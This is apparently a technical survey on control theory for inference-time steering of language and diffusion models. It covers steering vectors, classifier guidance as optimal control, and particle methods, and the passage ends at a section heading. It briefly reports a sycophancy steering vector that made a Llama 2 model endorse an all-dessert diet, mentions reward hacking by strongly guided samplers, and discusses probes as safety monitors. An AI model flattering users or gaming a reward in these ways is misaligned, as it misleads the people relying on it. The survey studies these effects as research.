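# Control theory and the steering of generative models during inference

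## Generation as a system with states, inputs and disturbances

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to make a changing system behave as intended by acting on it while it runs. Its standard examples are furnaces, aircraft and power grids, but in recent years researchers have also applied it to generative models, the neural networks that produce text, images and other data. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and most methods for changing that behaviour change the weights. Inference-time steering leaves the weights unchanged and acts on the model as it runs, by altering the probabilities of the next word, the numbers that pass between layers, or the intermediate versions of an image.

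Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace the link between the two fields to Norbert Wiener, who in 1948 identified feedback as the basic mechanism of self-regulating systems. They see the convergence with language models speeding up from 2023. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, support this convergence by arguing that something has to measure and correct the model during use, because safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list them all in advance. This argument is a little too strong, since a trained model also responds to its context, and engineers usually fit a controller's measuring device in advance too. A controller does add an explicit measurement and an explicit correction, which researchers can analyse separately from the network.

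### How the models produce text and images

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw information from earlier positions, a second operation transforms each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the vectors it received. The vectors between two layers are the model's activations. After the last layer the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

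p(y) = exp(z(y)/T) / Σ exp(z(y′)/T), summed over all tokens y′.

The temperature T sets how strongly sampling favours tokens with high logits. If two tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at T = 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again.

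A diffusion model makes an image in a different way. It starts from an array of pure random noise, already the size of the finished image (or of a compressed version of it). At each step the network F estimates the noise in the current array, and the program removes part of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise z:

s(t+1) = a(t)·[s(t) − b(t)·F(s(t), t)] + σ(t)·z(t).

The designer sets the schedule for a, b and σ in advance. Generation takes tens or hundreds of steps to produce an image. Here t increases from noise to image, although in much of the diffusion literature it decreases.

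### The controlled system

Both procedures repeat a step whose result becomes the next starting point, and this is all that control theory needs to begin. Its general form is

s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t), w(t)).

The state s holds the quantities that determine how generation continues. The control input u is a change made from outside, and the disturbance w is any influence the controller does not set. The function f, called the dynamics, describes one step of generation. When u = 0, the system is the base model, which is the pretrained model without steering. A sensor is a function that scores the state or the text for some property, such as toxicity.

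In text generation, the state is the text so far. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, accordingly treat a language model as a discrete-time stochastic dynamical system, in which the oldest token drops out once the text exceeds the length the model can take in. Random sampling fits the formula exactly if w(t) is a random number between 0 and 1. The token probabilities are laid end to end along that interval, and the next token is the one whose segment contains w(t). The map f is then deterministic, and w is the only source of randomness.

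| System | State | One step | Control input | Disturbance | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text decoding | Text so far | One more token | Reweighted token probabilities | Random draw of the token | Classifier or reward model on partial text |
| Layers of a language model | Activations at one layer | One layer | Vector added to the activations | Error in a simplified model of the layers | Probe on the activations |
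| Image diffusion | Partly denoised image | One denoising step | Extra term in the denoising step | Fresh noise | Classifier that accepts noisy images |
| Conversation | Transcript so far | One exchange | Prompt or instruction | The other party's messages, results from tools | Classifier on the replies |

The row on layers differs from the others because a single pass through the network involves no random sampling. The text and the weights fully determine the activations, so disturbance there mostly means the difference between the real layers and whatever simpler model of them the controller uses.

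In the last row, whether a message counts as an input or a disturbance depends on whom the analysis treats as the controller. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat the prompt writer as the controller, who tries to get a particular output. Soatto and colleagues consider a skilled adversary writing the prompts while the designer tries to keep the system away from bad states. The same message is therefore an input in the first analysis and a disturbance in the second, and a proof that users can easily steer a model is bad news for an operator who wants to restrain it.

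### Open and closed loop

A heated room shows the difference between two kinds of control. Let s be the room's temperature, w the temperature outside and u the heating, and suppose that in each period the room loses a tenth of the difference between inside and outside:

s(t+1) = s(t) + 0.1·(w(t) − s(t)) + u(t).

When the outside temperature w is 10 degrees, a constant input u = 1 holds the room at 20. A boiler on a timer is an open-loop controller because its owner sets this input in advance. If w falls to 0, the boiler stays at u = 1 and the room cools to 10 degrees.

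A thermostat closes the loop by making the input depend on the measured state. For example, the rule u = 1 + 0.5·(20 − s) adds heat in proportion to how far the room is below 20 degrees. After the same change in the weather, the room settles at about 18.3 degrees. Purely proportional rules typically leave some error, but this error is far smaller than the timer's, and the rule doesn't require a weather forecast.

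Teaching material from Caltech gives two reasons for using feedback: it keeps a system working when its parameters change, and it lets a designer alter the system's dynamics. Altering the dynamics carries a risk, because a controller that measures the right quantity and pushes in the right direction can still make things worse by pushing too hard. If the 0.5 in the thermostat's rule is raised to 2, the deviation from the resting temperature is multiplied by −1.1 each period, and the room swings between too hot and too cold, further each time.

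A language model feeds its output back into its input, but this recurrence is not feedback control, because nothing in the base model compares a measurement with a target and corrects the difference. Similarly, Amo Alonso and Pavone call ordinary token-by-token decoding open loop because it makes each choice locally, without feedback on how the whole text turns out.

### Four axes

"Time" can mean several things in a generative model. Amo Alonso and Pavone separate four axes, each with its own state and its own steps:

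- the token axis, along which attention carries information from one position in the sequence to another;
- the depth axis, which runs through the layers;
- the generation axis, whose steps are decoding steps for text and denoising steps for images;
- the interaction axis, whose steps are exchanges with a user, a robot's surroundings or other software.

The axes are nested, so a single step on one requires a complete run of the axes below it. In the paper's flight-booking example, a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday, and the model agrees and asks whether the user prefers morning or afternoon. The model's whole reply is one step on the interaction axis, but producing it takes eleven steps on the generation axis, one per token. At one of these steps, the reply so far ends in "after" and the next token will be "noon". To compute that token, the network passes the activations through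 every layer. In this example, the prediction is still generic at layer 8 and is practically "noon" by layer 24. Inside each layer, attention at the last position gathers information from the tokens before it, mainly from "after".

Designers determine most of what happens on the token axis when they choose an architecture. Steering a finished model happens on the other three axes, which differ considerably in what a controller can measure and change.

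On the depth axis, anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read and overwrite every number in the activations. Control engineers call this state feedback, the most favourable case. The usual sensor is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form, it computes w·h + b from an activation h, where w is a fitted weight vector (not the disturbance) and b is a fitted number. Probes began as a diagnostic tool, but according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), recent work has turned them into safety monitors that often detect trouble earlier and with less computation than classifiers that process text. The input on this axis is a vector u added to h before the next layer.

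On the generation axis, a controller can measure the unfinished text or image and change the token probabilities or the denoising step. For text, this requires access to the probabilities but not the activations. The long horizon makes control difficult, because a correction to the fifth token changes the state from which every later token follows, while a correction at one layer has to account only for the remaining layers in the same pass.

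On the interaction axis, the controller sends text and receives text back. It has access only to an output of the system, not the full state, which is called output feedback. Part of the dynamics is now a person or a website, which no one has equations for. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this the hardest axis to control. They want control here to be the last line of defence, because the inner loops have already finished by then.

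Each controller that Amo Alonso and Pavone survey works on one axis and does not account for the others. In deployment the loops would interact. A system prompt shifts the starting point of every layer, and a vector added at layer 13 changes the probabilities that a decoding controller acts on. Cascaded control theory covers such arrangements, in which the target set by a slow loop acts as a disturbance on a faster one, but according to Amo Alonso and Pavone, no one has yet applied it to these controllers.

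### Directions and steering vectors

Activations have thousands of coordinates, and none is labelled "polite" or "dangerous". Control on the depth axis therefore relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the empirical idea that many properties of a text correspond to directions in activation space. In the classic example from word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman".

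The idea is less settled than its popularity suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some of them this way. Counterexamples count against the strong version. For instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, and no single vector can mean "one day later". The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as a feature it doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that such claims are definite only when they specify a model, layer, feature and dataset. Even a small change in how the feature is defined can matter. In a network trained on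 the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%.

A probe may recover a property from the activations even when later layers don't use the direction it finds. That direction is then a sensor but not a reliable actuator, because pushing the activations along it need not change the output. Only an intervention can show whether it does. The theory is also weakest for the middle layers, where steering is most effective in experiments, because the proofs that training favours linear structure cover the final layer.

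The basic intervention is the steering vector. One collects a set of prompts or texts that show the desired property and a set that lack it, runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages,

v = μ₊ − μ₋ and h′ = h + αv.

The number α sets the steering strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built the two sets from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the other letter, so subtraction cancelled most of what the texts had in common. They added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. With the sycophancy vector added at layer 13 and α = 2, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters was asked about eating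 only dessert at every meal and called it a great idea. With α = −2, it declined to recommend the diet.

Averaged over the 50 test questions for each behaviour, the effect is less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, raising α from −1 to 0 to 1 increased the mean probability of the answer that accepts correction by humans from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83. For sycophancy, the same settings gave 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the vector slightly lowered the score it was meant to raise. Larger multipliers degraded the text.

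Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain part of this mathematically. They prove their main results for a simplified, perfectly trained model in which each concept is its own separate set of tokens. In this model, the probability of the target concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve, but the probabilities of most individual tokens rise, peak and then fall. The model's error in predicting ordinary text grows as α² near zero, so even a small α increases the error, but only slightly. They also show that in a standard transformer, as α grows without limit, the logits approach values that depend on v and no longer on the prompt, because the added vector outweighs the rest of the activation. Experiments on eleven language models produced curves with the same broad shapes, although in some cases strong steering produced runs of punctuation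 instead of the concept.

In control terms, h′ = h + αv is open-loop, like a boiler on a timer. It adds the same input whatever the value of h. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a main limitation because the method ignores how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine the result. Vectors that work on average are known to have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some prompts. Braun (2026) studied this problem in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets of behaviours on one Llama 2 model. Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences averaged to produce v pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along v. Both conditions can be checked before deploying the vector.

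Prompting is simpler than steering and sometimes works better. Panickssery and colleagues found that their steering vectors shifted scores for most behaviours beyond what a system prompt achieved. On the larger benchmark AxBench, however, prompting often beat existing steering methods, as Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Steering Vector*. They suspect this is because those methods apply one fixed shift, in one step, at every position. They instead use a learned flow that moves each activation along a path that depends on its current value. It was the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench, with two Gemma 2 models. This result is encouraging for state-dependent inputs, but it doesn't isolate feedback as the cause, because the method also learns curved, multi-step paths that a single vector cannot follow.

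### What control theory can guarantee

Better average scores are only part of the attraction. Control theory also offers proofs, and they come in several kinds:

- Optimality: no other allowed controller achieves a lower value of a stated cost.
- Reachability: some allowed sequence of inputs takes the system from a given start to a given target, or none does.
- Invariance: a trajectory that starts inside a chosen set never leaves it.
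- Stability: the effect of a small disturbance stays small or dies out.
- Robustness: a property continues to hold under every disturbance or modelling error up to a stated size.

Each of these is a conditional statement about a mathematical object. The conditions are easy to meet for the heated room because the equation is short, the thermometer measures the temperature the owner cares about, and "between 18 and 22 degrees" fully specifies the goal. A generative model has one advantage, which is that anyone with the weights can compute f exactly, rerun it from any saved state and try out inputs at will. No engineer can do this with a chemical plant. But f has thousands of dimensions per token and is strongly nonlinear, and Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that one can rarely predict or certify its behaviour by inspection. Most proofs therefore concern a simplified version of f or rely on sampling.

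Specifying what is safe is a separate problem, because harm, unlike temperature, cannot be measured directly. The safe set in such a proof is usually the set of states to which a trained classifier gives a good score, so the proof establishes only that the score stays good. It is therefore an open question which of these guarantees still hold when the system is a large neural network and safety is defined by a learned score.

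## Guiding diffusion models: classifier guidance as optimal control

Diffusion models are a natural first case because the most common way of steering them matches the exact solution to a control problem under conditions that rarely hold in practice. That solution determines the distribution of the final images. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how far practical samplers depart from it, and why.

### Classifier guidance and its weight

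Suppose a model has learned to generate photographs of every kind and a user wants only dogs. The state X_t is the partly denoised image at time t, which now runs continuously from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), and p_t is the density of X_t when the base model runs alone. Denoising relies on the gradient ∇log p_t(x), the direction in which a small change to x raises its log-density fastest. This gradient is called the score, but it is unrelated to the score a classifier gives. The network F from the previous section estimates the noise, and dividing that estimate by the current noise level and reversing its sign gives the score.

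To generate dogs, the sampler needs the score of p_t(x|y), the density of partly denoised images that will end up with the label y = "dog". Bayes' rule splits it into two terms:

∇log p_t(x|y) = ∇log p_t(x) + ∇log p_t(y|x).

The base model already provides the first term. The second term is the gradient of a classifier that estimates from a noisy image how likely the finished image is to show a dog. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced this method, called classifier guidance, in 2021. In control terms, this is a closed loop, with the classifier as the sensor and its gradient as the control input.

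Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the separate classifier in 2022. They trained one network to estimate the score both with and without the label, so that a subtraction yields the classifier's gradient. Their method, classifier-free guidance, runs the sampler with

∇log p_t(x|y) + γ·[∇log p_t(x|y) − ∇log p_t(x)],

where γ is the guidance weight. At γ = 0 this is ordinary conditional generation, and at γ = −1 the label has no effect. Azangulov, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Guidance via Stochastic Optimal Control*, give 3 to 16 as the common range for images and describe the choice as heuristic.

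With m = 1 + γ, the formula adds m times the classifier's gradient to the unconditional score. Azangulov and colleagues cite two 2024 papers showing that the finished images do not follow a density proportional to p(x)·p(y|x)^m. Two half-denoised images, A and B, illustrate why. From A, the run is equally likely to end in an image that the classifier rates at 0.9 or one it rates at 0.1. From B, it always ends in an image rated at 0.6. With m = 4, that density would weight finished images by the fourth power of their rating, which averages about 0.33 from A and 0.13 from B, so guidance should favour A. But a classifier for noisy images returns the average rating, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and the fourth powers of these are about 0.06 and 0.13, so guidance favours B. The discrepancy arises because guidance averages the ratings before taking the power instead of after, and the order matters unless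 m = 1.

### The control problem behind the gradient

Written in continuous time, the base model follows

dX = b(X, t) dt + σ(t) dW,

where the drift b is the average direction of denoising and dW is the fresh noise, the disturbance in this system. A controller adds an input u, scaled by the noise level:

dX = [b(X, t) + σ(t)·u] dt + σ(t) dW.

The controller should end in images with a high reward r(X₁) and use little force on the way. Stochastic optimal control expresses this as minimising

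E[ ½ ∫|u|² dt − λ·r(X₁) ].

The first term is the control energy. By Girsanov's theorem, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the steered runs from the base model's runs, which measures how much the two distributions differ. The constant λ therefore sets how much divergence from the base model one unit of reward offsets. Without the energy term, the best policy would always produce the single image with the highest reward.

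Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solve this problem in four steps, which take the following form with the costs scaled as above. Let J(x, t) be the value function, here the smallest expected cost from state x at time t onward. Over a short interval, J changes through the drift, through the spreading effect of the noise and through the energy spent, and the best input makes the sum as small as possible. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

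−∂J/∂t = min over u of { (b + σu)·∇J + ½σ²ΔJ + ½|u|² }, with J(x, 1) = −λr(x),

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. The expression in braces is quadratic in u, and its minimum lies at u = −σ∇J. Putting this back leaves a squared gradient, −½σ²|∇J|², which makes the equation nonlinear and hard to solve. The substitution J = −log h removes it. The squared terms cancel and what remains is

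∂h/∂t + b·∇h + ½σ²Δh = 0, with h(x, 1) = exp(λr(x)).

This linear equation governs conditional expectations of the base process, so its solution is

h(x, t) = E[ exp(λr(X₁)) | X_t = x ],

with the expectation taken over unsteered runs. The value function is −log h, and the optimal extra drift is σ²∇log h (σσᵀ∇log h when σ is a matrix). Probabilists call this change to a process Doob's h-transform, after Joseph Doob. It gives each path its original probability multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(λr(X₁)), and when the start of the run causes no trouble, the finished images follow the tilted distribution

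p*(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(λr(x)).

Classifier guidance is the special case in which exp(λr(x)) = p(y|x), the probability that a finished image x has the label y. Then h(x, t) is the expected value of that probability given the current noisy image. An ideal noisy-image classifier computes this same value, so ∇log h is the gradient of its log-probability. For a weight m other than 1, the correct function is E[p(y|X₁)^m | X_t = x], but a weighted classifier uses the m-th power of E[p(y|X₁) | X_t = x], as in the example of images A and B. *WEIRDO* (Suchkov, 2026) lists three requirements for exact classifier guidance: an exact classifier for noisy images, a scale of 1, and a matching distribution of starting points. Other scales change the final distribution by an amount that no one has quantified. Controlled decoding, covered in the next section, applies the same reweighting to text, one token at a time.

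### Where the run starts

The requirement on starting points comes from how the h-transform normalizes probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each path from x₀ by exp(λr(X₁))/h(x₀, 0), and dividing by h(x₀, 0) makes the probabilities for that start add up to one. The controller can therefore change what follows a given start but not how often that start occurs.

Suppose two starting noises are equally likely. The base model makes a good image from the first with probability 0.9 and from the second with probability 0.1, and the reward multiplies the weight of a good image by 9. Half of the base model's images are good, so 90% of the images in the tilted distribution should be good. Steering produces 98.8% good images from the first noise and 50% from the second, which averages to only 74%.

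The discrepancy disappears if every run begins at the same point, because there is then only one normalising constant. It also disappears if the finished image is statistically independent of the starting noise, because h(x₀, 0) then has the same value for every x₀. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed in 2025 that the noise schedule σ(t)² = 2(1−t)/t achieves this independence. They call it memoryless because it adds enough noise early on to remove the influence of the starting point. The schedule is infinite at t = 0 and numerically unstable nearby, so practitioners substitute milder ones. For Gaussian data, Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that none of these substitutes reproduces the tilt exactly, because the mean moves too little and the variance stays too large. A sampler could instead draw its starting noise from the correct tilted distribution, as Suchkov assumes, but this requires h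 at time 0.

### A worked example

A one-dimensional case shows how the exact correction compares with a common shortcut. Without steering, the process starts at 0 and follows dX = dW, so X₁ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward is r(x) = −x²/2, which is highest at 0. Because the start is fixed, the tilt is exact. Multiplying the density of X₁ by exp(−λx²/2) and normalizing gives a normal density with variance 1/(1+λ).

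From state x at time t, the unsteered process ends at x plus noise of variance 1−t. Averaging exp(−λX₁²/2) over that noise gives

h(x, t) = (1 + λ(1−t))^(−1/2) · exp( −λx² / [2(1 + λ(1−t))] ),

so the exact correction is ∇log h = −λx/(1 + λ(1−t)).

The shortcut replaces the average over possible endings with one predicted ending. A denoising network can estimate the clean image from a noisy one in a single evaluation. The sampler applies the reward to this estimate and follows its gradient. In the example, the predicted ending is x itself, so the correction is −λx at all times and the final variance is (1 − exp(−2λ))/(2λ). At λ = 4, the two rules compare as follows.

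| | Exact correction | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Correction near t = 0 | −0.8x | −4x |
| Correction near t = 1 | −4x | −4x |
| Final variance | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Mean reward | −0.10 | −0.0625 |
| Control energy | 0.405 | 0.875 |
| Total cost (energy − λ × mean reward) | 0.805 | 1.125 |

The shortcut gets a higher reward but is the worse controller, because it uses more than twice the energy and concentrates the samples too tightly. It steers too strongly early in the run because it corrects at each step as if no later step would correct anything. The exact rule amounts to a plan to move steadily from x to x/(1 + λ(1−t)) over the remaining time, which leaves much of the correction to later steps. The two rules agree closely for small λ, but as λ grows, the shortcut's variance falls towards half of the correct value.

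### What practical guidance does instead

There is no formula for h in an image model, so samplers estimate it. The plug-in method draws k possible finished images from the current state, averages exp(λr) over them and takes the gradient of the logarithm. This estimate is biased because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the average correction becomes λ∇E[r(X₁) | X_t = x], the gradient of the expected reward multiplied by λ. In the worked example this is again −λx.

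Dandapanthula and Boffi worked out the consequences for Gaussian data with variance V and the reward −|x − a|², where a is a target point, using the memoryless schedule and letting the step size go to zero. The exact tilt has variance V/(1+2λV), but the one-sample plug-in method produces V·exp(−2λV). With V = 1 and λ = 2, which gives the same tilt as the worked example, these variances are 0.20 and 0.018. The collapse is much worse than in the worked example, partly because their sampler follows a deterministic version of the process, in which no fresh noise restores the spread. The mean should move 80% of the way from the base mean to a, but by their formula it overshoots a by 28% of that distance.

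The same paper shows that more samples help slowly. The distance between the output with k samples and the output with one is at most a constant times √(log k), so going from 8 samples to 64 raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.4. Earlier work attributed reward hacking, the tendency of strongly guided samplers to produce unnatural images with high rewards, to complicated neural reward functions or biases from training. In this paper, the reward is a simple quadratic and the base model is exact, so the estimate of h is enough to cause the problem.

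Plug-in guidance is also poor at dividing samples between separate groups of images. Suppose the base distribution has two equal bumps, at −μ and +μ, and the reward is 0 on the right and −R on the left. The tilted distribution puts a share 1/(1 + exp(−λR)) on the right, about 98% when λR = 4. The plug-in method leaves this share at 50% for any finite k, because the reward is flat on each side and its gradient is zero. A step-shaped reward is an extreme case, but smooth rewards also cause difficulty because endings drawn from a state near one bump seldom land in the other. Running the sampler n times and keeping the output with the highest reward raises the share to 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for four runs. This helps recover missed groups, but it doesn't generally sample the tilted distribution, because the share depends on n and not on λ. When λR = 1, for example, the correct share is 73%, so four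 runs put too many samples on the right.

For over-concentration within one group, the paper proposes a remedy that takes less computation: lowering λ early in the run. In the worked example, replacing λ by λ/(1 + λ(1−t)) makes the shortcut exact, and the paper's damping schedule does the same for Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. For real images, the paper treats the variance as a setting to tune. The schedule was tested on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was the brightness of one region, ordinary guidance brightened a picture by removing the welder, while damped guidance kept the welder. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fox orange. Across these image experiments, damping matched or beat eight-sample guidance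 with an eighth of the computation per step.

*Steepest Guidance* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the biased estimate by changing the target. It follows λσ²∇E[r(X₁) | X_t = x], the direction that raises the expected reward fastest at each moment, because finite samples can estimate this direction without bias. The paper proves that if the reward rises by λΓ, the KL divergence is exactly λ²Γ/2, where Γ measures the squared size of the gradient along the run. The worked example confirms this relation, since at λ = 4 the mean reward rises from −0.5 to −0.0625 and the KL divergence is 0.875. But those are the shortcut's figures. For an ordinary reward function, the steepest direction equals the average one-sample plug-in correction, so following an unbiased estimate of it still does not sample from the tilted distribution. The theorem guarantees a higher reward at a known KL divergence,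 which is a weaker claim than optimality.

*Variational Control for Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Pandey, Sofian and colleagues, 2025) keeps the control objective but simplifies the search for u. Its method minimises a terminal cost plus the KL divergence from the unguided run. If the input is added to the score, the exact solution includes classifier guidance as a special case. The method instead adds the input to the noisy image before it enters the network, so that its effect is nonlinear, and finds it by taking several gradient steps at each denoising step. To reduce computation, the researchers assume that all later steps will be unguided and evaluate the terminal cost only on the predicted clean image, the same two simplifications that caused the overshoot in the worked example. The method still performed well at recovering sharp ImageNet photographs from nonlinearly blurred ones.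 Its Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 34.31, against 78.07 for the best earlier method using a pretrained model.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance*, set up a new control problem from each current image, so the starting point is fixed. Their base process is already conditioned on the label, and the reward is log p(x|y) − log p(x), so the control covers only the extra push that classifier-free guidance adds. They too replace the expectation in h with a single predicted image, and they do not bound the resulting error. They prove that if the data lie in a flat subspace and the denoiser is the ideal linear one, the correction has no component outside that subspace. On DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, their method lowered FID from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250 denoising steps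 and from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25.

These gains are real, but FID measures resemblance to real photographs, so a sampler can improve its FID without coming any closer to p(x)·exp(λr(x)). Neither paper's theory shows that its practical method samples that distribution.

The guidance weight can also be the control input. Azangulov and colleagues keep the direction of classifier-free guidance and let its weight γ vary with the time, the image and the label. They maximise the expected log-probability of the label minus α times the KL divergence from unguided sampling. A controller that ignored the effect of its current weight on later states would use γ = 1/α throughout. For a mixture of four Gaussians, where they could solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation numerically, the best weight varied with both the time and the state.

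On real models, the trained weights depended only on time, because unstable gradients in the score network prevented a full dependence on the state. With the small ImageNet model at α = 10, the trained schedule raised an outside classifier's confidence from 0.817 to 0.821 compared with the constant weight, but FID worsened from 4.14 to 4.86. At α = 5, confidence rose from 0.831 to 0.836 and FID worsened from 5.67 to 7.16. The gains in confidence were very small, while the damage to image statistics was noticeable. This is consistent with the theory, since the stated objective did not include FID, but it shows that an optimality result is worth little when the objective omits something the user cares about.

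### Learning h from data

We can also learn h before sampling, without changing the base model. Since h(x, t) is the average of exp(λr(X₁)) given the noisy image, ordinary regression can estimate it. We add noise to example images and train a small network to predict each clean image's reward weight from the noisy version.

Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, explain that this is not enough because the sampler uses ∇log h, and an accurate estimate of a function can have an inaccurate gradient. For example, sin(nx)/n shrinks to zero as n grows, while its derivative cos(nx) keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. They therefore penalize the size of the gradient during training. For data in a bounded region and suitably bounded reward weights, they prove that the estimated correction converges to the true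 one as the number of examples grows. They also show that the generated distribution converges to the tilted one in Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far probability mass would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the true h also has a gradient, the penalty distorts the estimate somewhat, so its weight must shrink as the data accumulate.

Suchkov avoids this distortion by penalising violations of the linear equation for h derived above. The true h satisfies that equation, so its penalty is zero. The analysis assumes an exact score from the base model, data in a bounded region and a positive, bounded reward weight. When the weight is also bounded away from zero, the squared error of the correction falls at the rate n^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data. The result covers a window of times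 that excludes both ends of the run. Within that window, it also implies a bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of partly denoised images under the estimated and exact corrections.

The dimension d in the exponent is a serious limitation. With d = 2, halving the squared error takes about four times as many examples. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so the same reduction would take about 2^1537 times as many. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. Chang and colleagues prove rates that depend on this smaller dimension when the data lie in a linear subspace. Suchkov expects a similar improvement but has not proved it.

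Suchkov's experiments show that the theory is precise but far from practice. In one dimension, where the true h is available, a version of the estimator for smoother functions had a measured exponent of 0.842, against a predicted 0.857. The next test steered a model of small photographs, trained on CIFAR-10, towards animals. At scale 1, which the theorem addresses, guidance achieved 11.7% of the change in reward that the exact tilt would bring, and FID rose only from 24.5 to 24.7. Multiplying the correction by 20 raised the share of animals from 65% to 83%, but no theorem covers that setting. On handwritten digits, the same multiplication produced 176% of the exact tilt's change in reward. A scaled correction can thus fall short of the tilt or go well past it, and a user who doesn't already know the tilt can't directly tell which has happened.

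### Particle methods

Sequential Monte Carlo, also called a particle method, runs M copies of the sampler from different noises and steers them by selection. At chosen times, it gives each partly denoised image a weight, called a potential, that reflects how promising the image looks. It then draws M images with replacement, in proportion to their weights, so promising images appear several times and poor ones tend to vanish. The copies continue with fresh noise until the next selection. Selection replaces runs from poor starts with copies of runs from good ones, so it can shift probability between starting noises and between groups of images. The correction on a single run often cannot do this.

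The output follows the tilted distribution if the potentials are right, the base model is exact and the number of copies is unlimited. *Theoretical Guarantees for SMC-Guided Diffusion Sampling* (Strasman, Cardoso and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the error when these conditions don't hold. The bound applies to any average computed from the output, provided the quantity averaged grows no faster than the square of the image's size. One part of the bound falls as 1/√M, where M is the number of copies, so using four times as many copies halves it. The other part does not depend on M and comes from the starting distribution, the finite step size, and errors in the learned score and the potentials.

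The proof assumes that the learned score pulls distant states back towards the centre and grows at most linearly, that the steps are small enough, that the data have a smooth positive density, and that the potentials are positive and bounded. Under these conditions, later steps dampen earlier errors, so an error near the start affects the finished images less than an equal error near the end. In a test with a mixture of four Gaussians, for which exact answers exist, the error first fell at roughly the predicted rate and then levelled off when the base model's own errors dominated.

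This is the most complete account of error in guidance so far, because it includes the base model's errors as well as the controller's. But using it with M copies takes M times the computation, and Suchkov notes that in high dimensions the weights tend to degenerate, with a few copies getting nearly all the weight.

### What a known h guarantees

If h is known, and the start is fixed or independent of the end, the finished images follow p(x)·exp(λr(x)) up to normalisation, and no other controller achieves a lower value of the stated cost. This result describes the whole distribution exactly, which is much stronger than improving the average reward, but it requires knowing h. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite proofs that exact reward tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards, so there is almost certainly no efficient method for all cases.

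Even a perfect tilt makes bad images rarer without excluding them. If a bad image's reward is D lower than a good one's, tilting multiplies the odds of the bad image relative to the good one by exp(−λD), which is positive for every finite λ and D. Suppose the base model produces a forbidden image once in 100 runs, all other images have the same reward, and forbidden images have a reward 1 lower. With λ = 5, the rate drops to about one in 14,700, or about 68 forbidden images per million.

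Azangulov and colleagues prove that guided samples almost surely stay within the support of p(x|y), roughly the set of images that ordinary conditional generation can produce, if the data are bounded, the label has positive probability, the scores are exact, and the guidance weight is positive and bounded. In theory, strong guidance cannot produce images outside this set, but in practice it can push a run into regions where the network has learned the score poorly. The theorem does not rule out any image within the set, so a forbidden image that the conditional model can produce remains possible.

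Giving forbidden images a reward of minus infinity would remove them from the tilted distribution. h(x, t) would then be proportional to the expected reward weight, counting only allowed final images, and the correction could grow without limit near the edge of the allowed set as the run ends. The estimate of h would therefore have to be accurate where h is steepest. Suchkov's rates and the error bound for particle methods do not cover this case because both assume strictly positive weights, so hard constraints on denoising need the barrier functions described later.

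## Controlled decoding: choosing tokens with a value function

The control problem behind diffusion guidance has a direct counterpart in text generation, where the controller changes the probabilities of the next token instead of steering an image. The discrete version is easier to solve because a short calculation replaces the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, but practical methods still have to estimate the function h, as they do in diffusion.

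### The decision process

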